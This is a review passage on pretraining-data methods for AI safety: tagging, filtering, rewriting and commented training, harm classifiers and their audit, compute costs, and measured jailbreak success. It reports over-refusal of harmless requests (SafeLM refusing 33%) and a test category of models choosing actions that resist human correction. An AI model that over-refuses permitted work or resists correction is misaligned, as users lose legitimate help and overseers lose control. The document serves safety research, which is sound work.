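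Web crawls already record each page's address, which can serve as a tag without any scoring. Gao and colleagues trained with these tags and matched a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained without them, using a third less data. Putting Wikipedia's address before the prompt also made toxic output several times less likely than with a model trained and prompted without addresses. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked too, so the main benefit seems to come from showing which documents share a source. However, an address can't mark one abusive comment on an otherwise harmless site.

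Results for quality tags are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that tagging text with its URL sped up training, but tagging it with quality scores or topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help if they are fine-grained, and that training on 60 billion tagged tokens matched training on 100 billion untagged ones. Cui and colleagues used only five quality levels and still saw gains, but mostly in mathematics and code. In their tests on those subjects, a model trained with quality tags did no better than one trained without them unless the prompt also contained a tag.

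Richer tags take much more compute. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced "good" and "bad" with 844 features of the text. They extracted these with a sparse autoencoder attached to a 4-billion-parameter model, so that they wouldn't have to decide before training which behaviours they might later want to control. Labelling took only 5 to 10% of the compute budget for a 3-billion-parameter model, because the model trained on the same 54 billion tokens about nine times. If it had trained on new text throughout, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining run. The 2P rule gives a similar figure, 44%.

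### What errors cost under tagging and under removal

| Scorer's decision | If the developer removes flagged text | If the developer tags it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, flagged | The model never learns it | The model learns it under "bad" |
| Harmful text, missed | The model learns it as ordinary text | The model learns it under "good" |
| Harmless text, flagged | The model never learns it | The model learns it, but is less likely to produce similar text under "good" |

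In the earlier example of 15 billion documents, the scorer missed 750,000 of the 15 million harmful ones. These make up about one in 20,000 of the documents left after removal, or of those marked "good" after tagging, so they should do about the same damage either way as long as the "good" prompt works. But the tagged model has learned from all 15 million harmful documents, twenty times as many as the filtered one, which matters if an attacker gets around the prompt.

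False positives do less harm under tagging than under deletion, but they still affect the model's output. If a developer had used C4's blocklist to tag pages instead of deleting them, the "good" token would have preceded 58% of the pages in African American English and 94% of those in White-aligned English. With a "good" prompt, the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English in the model's output would be about 40% lower than in the crawl. Deleting the pages would cause the same imbalance, but the tagged model would have trained on all the pages in African American English, so it should understand users who write in that dialect better than a filtered model would.

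Low precision also changes what the tag means. If most of the documents marked "bad" are ordinary biology, the model learns to associate "bad" with biology in general, and the "good" prompt steers it away from the whole subject.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured the effect of marking too much or too little. They mark only hazardous sentences and leave the marker out when the model is in use, which reverses Korbak and colleagues' use of the tags. They further trained finished chat models on 5,000 of the WMDP papers, with the marker in front of the hazardous sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions after the marker and refuse the same questions without it.

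They rated each model by the harmonic mean of the share of its accuracy it lost on WMDP's biology questions and the share it kept on ordinary virology questions. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 from fine-tuning alone, with no sentences marked in the papers, and 0.83 with 40% of sentences marked. The model gave more hazardous answers when fewer sentences were marked and lost virology knowledge when more were. The best setting matched how hazardous the fine-tuning questions were, so the right threshold for the tags depends on the later training as well as on the scorer.

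### Leaving the knowledge in the model

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic object that conditional training still teaches the model harmful knowledge, which an attacker may be able to extract with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Scores rose over Korbak and colleagues' ten rounds of attacks, which supports this objection. Anyone with a copy of the model also controls the tags and can use them to ask for "bad" text.

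Part of this weakness comes from putting the tag in the same stream as the text, where an attacker's words can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues gave their tags a separate input that the text can't change. They steered the model towards various concepts and had another model search for wording that would undo the steering. The steering kept 92% of its strength, compared with 26% when they steered an ordinary chat model of similar size through its prompt. Attacks that changed the model's internal activity weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods, so the separate input doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

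Lee and colleagues accept the same limit and recommend their method only for models that stay on the developer's servers. For those models, it has a clear advantage over training only on refusals. Their 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79% to 18%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its average on three groups of general questions fell from 80% to 74%. Training only on refusals cut the WMDP biology score to 2%, but it also cut the general average to 48%. However, the marked model refused 30% of ordinary virology questions when they were asked without answer options.

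Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it has to withhold. In their experiments, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions without knowing the answers, but they were refusing a whole subject. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology is harder, and may require a model to know both.

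The objection is weaker when the problem is tone or conduct, because being rude takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is also why filtering works less durably on toxicity than on precise facts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford make the related point that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in other contexts. Such a model may also be worse at recognising abuse, which it needs to do if it moderates a forum or answers an angry customer. For this kind of text, the developer may want the model to learn the unwanted examples under a label. SafeLM's developers also used harmfulness tags.

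A model can learn to recognise such text without being trained to generate it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept toxic Reddit sentences in the training text but masked their loss, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens. Their 1-billion-parameter model recognised toxic comments better than one trained on the same sentences without masking, and produced much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. Wang and colleagues also tried the unlikelihood loss, which is more sensitive to false positives because it trains the model to avoid the flagged words. They had to restrict it to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, and it still made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

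## One harm classifier used three ways: SafeLM and Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Two projects have used closely related versions of one harm classifier to decide what to do with toxic text. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built the classifier and used its ratings to remove, rewrite or tag text for SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the released version on a corpus of more than a trillion tokens and used the ratings to choose which documents would get a short added comment. They also audited the ratings and found that most of the high ones were too high.

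### A scale from 0 to 5

The classifier rates a text on a six-level scale, based on the most harmful content in it. FineWeb-Edu's rubric instead adds up points.

| Score | What the scoring instructions give as examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe |
| 1 | Mild swearing, alcohol, mild romance |
| 2 | Minor insults, or mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm |
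| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crime |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crime, personal details published without consent |

This scale mostly measures how offensive or unsuitable a text is, not how much dangerous knowledge it contains. A dry research paper on how a virus spreads between mammals would probably score 0 or 1.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of FineWeb on this scale and gave a short reason for each rating, which improved the ratings. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned several encoders to predict them. Since most web pages score 0, they added 9,000 toxic examples, from the message board 4chan and two research collections, to 30,000 FineWeb documents. (The main text of the paper puts the training set at 10,000 examples, so the exact size is unclear.)

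They also gave harmful examples more weight in training. For the larger encoders, an error on a text that scored above 0 counted a hundred times as much as an error on a safe one. With that weighting, a text with a 1% chance of being unsafe scores about the same as a text with a 50% chance would under an evenly weighted classifier. O'Brien and colleagues made almost the same choice in Deep Ignorance by setting their threshold at 0.0105.

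### How well the classifiers matched GPT-4o-mini

Maini and colleagues tested the classifiers on held-out FineWeb-Edu documents, using GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the reference. Recall at level 3, for example, is the share of documents GPT-4o-mini rated 3 or higher that the classifier also rated 3 or higher.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1, average over six levels | Recall at level 1 | Recall at level 3 |
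|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 137 million | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large (the released classifier) | 434 million | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8 billion | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 7 billion | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of gte-base and Qwen2.5 | – | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

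The profanity checker and Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen chatbot conversations, missed most of what GPT-4o-mini rated unsafe. The F1 scores look poor partly because they only count exact matches in level as correct, whereas a harm filter only needs to put documents on the correct side of a threshold. Even by that measure, the released classifier missed a third of the documents at level 3 or above. It probably rated many of them 1 or 2, since its recall at level 1 was much higher.

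The table doesn't report precision, so high recall can be misleading. Llama 3.1 had the best recall at level 3, but it also gave scores of 4 and 5 to many harmless pages. It gave a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure to an article about motorised sunglasses, because of a joke about "a massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you". A smaller Qwen model gave a 3 for illegal activity to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens.

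For SafeLM's own training text, Maini and colleagues ran both gte-base and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept the higher score. This flags everything that either model flags, including the false alarms of both. Adding Qwen raised recall at level 3 from 68% to 75%. If Qwen read all 600 billion tokens of the corpus, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the 2P rule, more than the 6.1 × 10²¹ needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same tokens once. Using gte-base alone would have added less than 3% to the training compute.

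The gte-base encoder reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and gte-large 2,048. In the tests, Maini and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and kept the highest score, so the classifiers processed whole documents. As in Deep Ignorance, keeping the highest score gives a long document more chances to be flagged by mistake.

### Removing, rewriting and tagging the same text

Maini and colleagues used the scores in steps and measured the effect of each. They first trained a model only on documents that scored 0, then added rewritten versions of the documents that scored 1 to 3. Llama 3.1 8B wrote these as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations for middle-school pupils, with explanations of why the subject was sensitive. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.

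A language model turned each document that scored 4 or 5 into a conversation in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. Llama then turned these conversations into short articles with a moral lesson. Finally, Maini and colleagues added harmfulness tags.

To test each version, they gave the models ordinary chat training that included examples of refusals. They then trained the models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, because unrelated training often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

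| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Removal alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They give no margins of error, so part of the five-point rise may be chance, but the result doesn't support deleting everything the classifier flags. Their filter was also so broad that it removed documents for mild swearing. Even so, the filtered model averaged 42.7% on nine general benchmarks, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 42.8%.

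The later steps show that refusals and moral lessons help, but each step also adds new text, some of which closely resembles the behaviour being tested. The drop from 33.6% to 25.1% may come mostly from training on refusals. A developer could probably write much of that training text without scoring a corpus, though it would cover a narrower range of subjects.

Rewriting harmful text takes far more compute than removing it. Generating the rewritten collection's more than 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a quarter of the training compute. The share is considerably higher in GPU-hours, because generating text uses a chip less efficiently than reading it. If a scorer mistakenly rates the sunglasses article 4, the process wastes compute and also turns the article into an example of an assistant refusing a harmless request.

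### How the tag works

The harmfulness tag in SafeLM is a single special token that marks unsafe text. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in every segment the classifier had flagged, and left safe text untagged. They inserted tags at a rate of 5% of the segment's length, so a 1,000-token segment got about 50. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best. Korbak and colleagues had instead put one "good" or "bad" token in front of each sentence.

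Tags make up about 5% of the tokens in flagged text and never appear in other text, so a model that predicts well should give the tag a probability of about 5% in clearly unsafe text and close to zero in clearly safe text. If half of the training text resembling a passage carried tags, the probability should be about 2.5%. The trained model can therefore serve as a harm classifier, because the software can read the tag's probability while the model generates text.

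The method for doing so is called Safe Beam Search. An ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, extends each with a number of likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. After the extension step, Safe Beam Search also calculates the probability that each candidate's next token would be the tag, and discards the half with the highest tag probabilities. It then keeps the most probable texts from the other half.

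This invented example is simplified to a single beam that grows by several words at once. The text so far is "My neighbour is".

| Candidate | Probability | Chance that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a complete idiot | 0.30 | 4% | Discarded |
| an awful person | 0.20 | 2% | Discarded |
| a retired nurse | 0.15 | 0.1% | Chosen |
| away this week | 0.10 | 0.1% | Less probable |

The search discards half of the candidates whatever their scores. It therefore drops good candidates over tiny differences in the tag's probability when all of them are harmless, and still continues with a harmful one if there is nothing else to choose. It also has to run the model on every candidate to get the tag's probability, whereas an ordinary beam search runs it only on the texts it keeps. With ten candidates per beam, this takes ten times as much computation per generated token.

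Adding the tags during pretraining worked much better than adding them later. In Maini and colleagues' tests after the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against the model that had tags only in chat training, compared with about 8% against the model that had learned them in pretraining. This fits Korbak and colleagues' finding that tagging from the start works better than tagging only at the end.

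### Scoring a trillion tokens of Dolma 3

Minder and colleagues applied the released classifier, gte-large, to 1.15 trillion tokens from the open corpus Dolma 3. Scoring took 579 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, which has the same generation of graphics processor as the H100. The classifier gave 77.4% of documents a score of 0, 9.7% a 1 and 8.2% a 2. Minder and colleagues treated the remaining 4.7%, which scored 3 or higher, as harmful.

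At the same rate, scoring 15 trillion tokens would take about 7,600 GPU-hours. That estimate may be too low for other corpora, because the run was suspiciously fast. By the 2P rule, a 434-million-parameter classifier needs 10²¹ FLOPs to process 1.15 trillion tokens, so each GPU would have had to sustain about 480 trillion FLOPs per second. The same chips sustained 415 trillion when Minder and colleagues trained their largest model, and scoring runs are usually less efficient than training. At FineWeb-Edu's rate, adjusted for the larger classifier, the 1.15-trillion-token run would have taken about 1,800 GPU-hours.

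The classifier must therefore have read well under 1.15 trillion tokens. At least some of the difference arises because Dolma 3 repeats its better documents two to seven times, and Minder and colleagues scored repeated documents only once per file. Cutting documents off at the classifier's limit of 2,048 tokens would also have saved time. Maini and colleagues split long documents into chunks instead, but Minder and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they didn't, a hateful passage past the limit would have had no effect on the document's score.

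The later steps definitely used only the openings of long documents. Minder and colleagues cut every document chosen for a comment to its first 1,920 tokens, both for the model that wrote the comments and for the one they trained. In *reflection sample 2k*, a data sample that Minder posted, documents are up to 558,000 characters long, but no comment appears after about the first 1,910 tokens.

### What the audit found

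To check the ratings, Minder and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rate samples of the flagged documents again.

| Classifier's score | Share of all documents | Claude's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% of the sample scored lower |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% of the sample scored lower |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% of 975 documents confirmed as 5, and 61% rated 0 or 1 |

Claude judged that only about 26 of the 975 documents in the most severe category belonged there. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, lists of piracy keywords, search engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code. Errors in the other direction were rare among flagged documents, with Claude raising only three of 1,000 from level 3 or 4 to level 5.

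A filter only requires the classifier to identify whether a document belongs at level 3 or above. In the audit, at most 15% of the documents it rated 3 belonged at that level or higher, and at most 39% of those it rated 5 did. Even if every document it rated 4 belonged at 3 or above, precision at the level-3 threshold would be no more than about 38%. The true figure is probably well below that, since many of the documents rated 4 must have dropped more than one level, which puts them below level 3.

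Harmful documents are rare, so low precision is expected, and giving harmful examples extra weight in training lowered it further. The classifier was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and toxic comments, which may be why it did badly on source code.

But some of the false alarms come from the scale's definition of harm, and more training examples wouldn't fix them. The scale assigns 5 to text that discloses personal details without consent, and a domain record often lists its owner's name, address and telephone number. A classifier that rates such a record 5 may be applying the written rule more literally than Claude did.

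Nobody has measured how well Claude's ratings on this scale match those of people. The classifier learned from GPT-4o-mini, so part of the disagreement could come from one language model being stricter than the other. That might explain a drop from 4 to 3, but it would hardly explain why 61% of the most severe category fell to 0 or 1.

The audit also couldn't measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because both samples contained only documents that had scored 3 or higher. The best available figure is the 66% recall at level 3 that Maini and colleagues measured on FineWeb-Edu. If that recall held for Dolma 3, the classifier would have missed about one harmful document for every two it caught. It may not hold, because Dolma 3 contains a wider range of text than FineWeb-Edu and the two studies used different reference models.

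### Why a false alarm did little harm

Minder and colleagues could use such an imprecise classifier because they kept the flagged documents. They trained on 500 billion of the scored tokens, including 27.6 billion from documents rated 3 or higher. To each of those documents they added a short first-person comment, which they call a reflection.

A language model wrote the comments, with a "constitution" of 35 articles about values in its instructions. Comments average 53 tokens and respond to the text before them, citing an article where one applies. Each comment follows the same special marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. The aim was to teach the model being trained, early in its training, how the assistant should judge what it reads. Minder and colleagues also prevented the model from using the comment as context for the rest of the document, so it learns almost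 exactly what it would have learned from the original text without the comment.

A false alarm therefore adds a few dozen tokens to a harmless document. A missed document stays in the corpus without a comment, as in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues also added comments to a random sample of harmless documents, equal in total tokens to the flagged set, so that the model wouldn't associate moral judgement only with toxic pages. Many false alarms just increased the number of harmless documents with comments.

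Deleting the flagged documents would have been much more wasteful. At 38% precision, a filter would have removed about 17 billion tokens of harmless text along with 10 billion of harmful text, assuming both kinds of document have the same average length.

The method has a weakness that doesn't depend on the classifier. Minder and colleagues inserted each comment at a random point, and the model that wrote it read only the text before that point. If a page is harmless until its last paragraph, most comments on it will come before the harmful part and won't mention it. Putting the comments at the end of documents instead slightly improved results on the moral dilemmas described below, but made the models clearly worse at following the constitution.

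### What the comments cost

| Job | GH200 GPU-hours | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 1.15 trillion tokens | 579 | 9% |
| Writing 51.4 million comments | about 13,000 | 207% |
| Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | 6,300 | 100% |

Generating the comments took twice as long as training the model and 22 times as long as scoring the corpus. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active), generated them. It used only 5 to 15% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed during generation, for the same reason that Essential-Web's labeller was slow at generating long answers.

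The compute needed depended heavily on which model wrote the comments. For twice as many documents, Minder and colleagues estimated between 10,800 GPU-hours with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5, a much larger model. They chose Qwen, although it needed more than twice the time of gpt-oss-120b, because a judge model accepted 95.4% of its comments, compared with 90.6% of gpt-oss-120b's. The difference was larger on the more harmful documents. The judge agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time.

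Each comment took about 0.9 seconds of GPU time. If flagged documents received half of the comments and at least 62% of those documents were false alarms, commenting on the false alarms took about 4,000 GPU-hours, seven times as much as scoring the whole corpus. A slower but more precise classifier could have saved more GPU time on comments than it added in scoring. Minder and colleagues could also have saved time without a better classifier by counting the false alarms towards their sample of harmless documents.

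These proportions are smaller for a large model, because the time needed to generate comments depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model. For the example of a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, commenting on the same share of documents would take about 390,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the GPU time for training. Scoring would take about 0.1%. The comments made up 0.55% of the training tokens.

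### How the filtered, plain and commented models compared

Minder and colleagues trained five models. One was plain, and one was filtered so that it learned nothing from documents rated 3 or higher. The other three got comments, either throughout pretraining, only in a late stage, or at both times. All five then had the same chat training, in which the assistant's answers reflect the constitution.

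On eight sets of attacks, all of the models trained with comments gave harmful answers less often than the plain and filtered models. Adding comments only late in training was enough to get this benefit, but not to change the models' choices on questions about values.

In one test of values, the model must pick which of four actions fits the constitution without being shown the constitution, so guessing would score 25%. At 1.7 billion parameters, the plain model scored 26%, the filtered one 30%, and the one with comments throughout 37%. At 3 billion parameters, the plain model scored 55.2% and the commented one 66.7%. The commented model had an advantage because its comments came from the same constitution.

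Moral dilemmas written by other researchers give better evidence. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with comments chose the risky action 18 points less often than the plain model, while filtering brought no such improvement. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gain from comments was only two points. The exception was one category, actions that resist human correction, which the plain model was the least likely to choose.

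The comments seem to work only in combination with the documents they discuss. In a 1.7-billion-parameter variant, Minder and colleagues kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. Its score on the constitution test fell to about the level of the plain model, though it resisted attacks slightly better. Commenting on only harmful documents, or only harmless ones, also did worse than commenting on both. So a developer can't count on getting the benefits of both filtering and commenting by applying them to the same text.

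The later chat training also had a large effect. Attacks on the model that had received comments at both times succeeded 12% of the time when the chat training used answers based on the constitution, and 39% of the time when it used ordinary answers. Further training on chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and comments gave no clear protection. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2%.

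Maini and colleagues reported the opposite for SafeLM, whose refusals mostly survived unrelated training. The two projects added different kinds of text and trained their models differently afterwards, and SafeLM's best result also depended on the tags. It would be risky to assume that safety added in pretraining will survive any later training by a user.

Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, which was pretrained on about ten times as much text as their own 1.7-billion-parameter models. It resisted attacks better than their models but refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14 to 17% for theirs. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own chat training, it refused 17% of harmless requests and attacks succeeded more often. Much of SafeLM's resistance to attacks and its refusal of harmless requests therefore came from its chat training rather than from the classifier or the rewritten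 text.

Rewriting may also have made SafeLM more vulnerable to some attacks. In an earlier blog post with the same title (2026), which the paper has since replaced, Minder and colleagues found SafeLM relatively weak against harmful requests presented as educational questions. They suspect this is because SafeLM was trained on so much harmful material rewritten as lessons.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering conduct

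Neither project found that removing toxic text made a model safer, although Deep Ignorance had reported that removing biology text reduced a model's dangerous knowledge. To see whether the kind of harm explained the difference, O'Brien and colleagues tested SafeLM's models. Filtering made these models more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of the unwanted behaviour before the request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text can limit what a model knows but not how it behaves. A few examples in a prompt are enough for a model to write another insult, but they don't supply the facts it needs to answer a new question about pathogens.

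A model may also need to know about bad conduct to avoid it. Minder et al. and Maini et al. both explain their results this way, and the explanation fits the finding that masking harmful documents removed much of the comments' benefit. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models are a counterexample, since they could still refuse medical questions, but a medical question is easier to recognise than a disguised harmful request.

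The toxicity results also conflict less than they seem to with earlier ones in which filtering helped. Welbl and colleagues' filters on C4 made a model less likely to produce toxic text after a harmless prompt. The newer tests measure whether a model complies when someone tries to make it misbehave. Filtering can reduce how often a model produces toxic text by default without making it more resistant to such attempts, so a developer should decide which of the two matters before paying for a filter.

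The comparison between knowledge and conduct isn't clean, though, because the filters differed in scope and recall. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for a narrow subject with high recall, at least on text like the papers behind their benchmark. Minder and colleagues filtered for a broad set of harms with a classifier that had missed a third of the harmful documents in Maini and colleagues' test. A reader of the blog post suggested that its filter had left too much harmful text behind, and the reply called the classifier "far from perfect". Rathi and Radford found that even a few percent of wrong labels removed much of a filter's effect, so a filter that missed this much might have failed on knowledge too.

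The result from SafeLM's strictest filter is harder to dismiss, because attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The filter kept only documents that scored 0, and its two combined scorers caught 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini rated 1 or higher. Some toxic text must still have got through, but a filter this strict already removes a lot of harmless text. The released classifier rated 22.6% of Dolma 3 documents above 0, so keeping only those that scored 0 would have removed nearly five times as many documents as Minder and colleagues' filter did.
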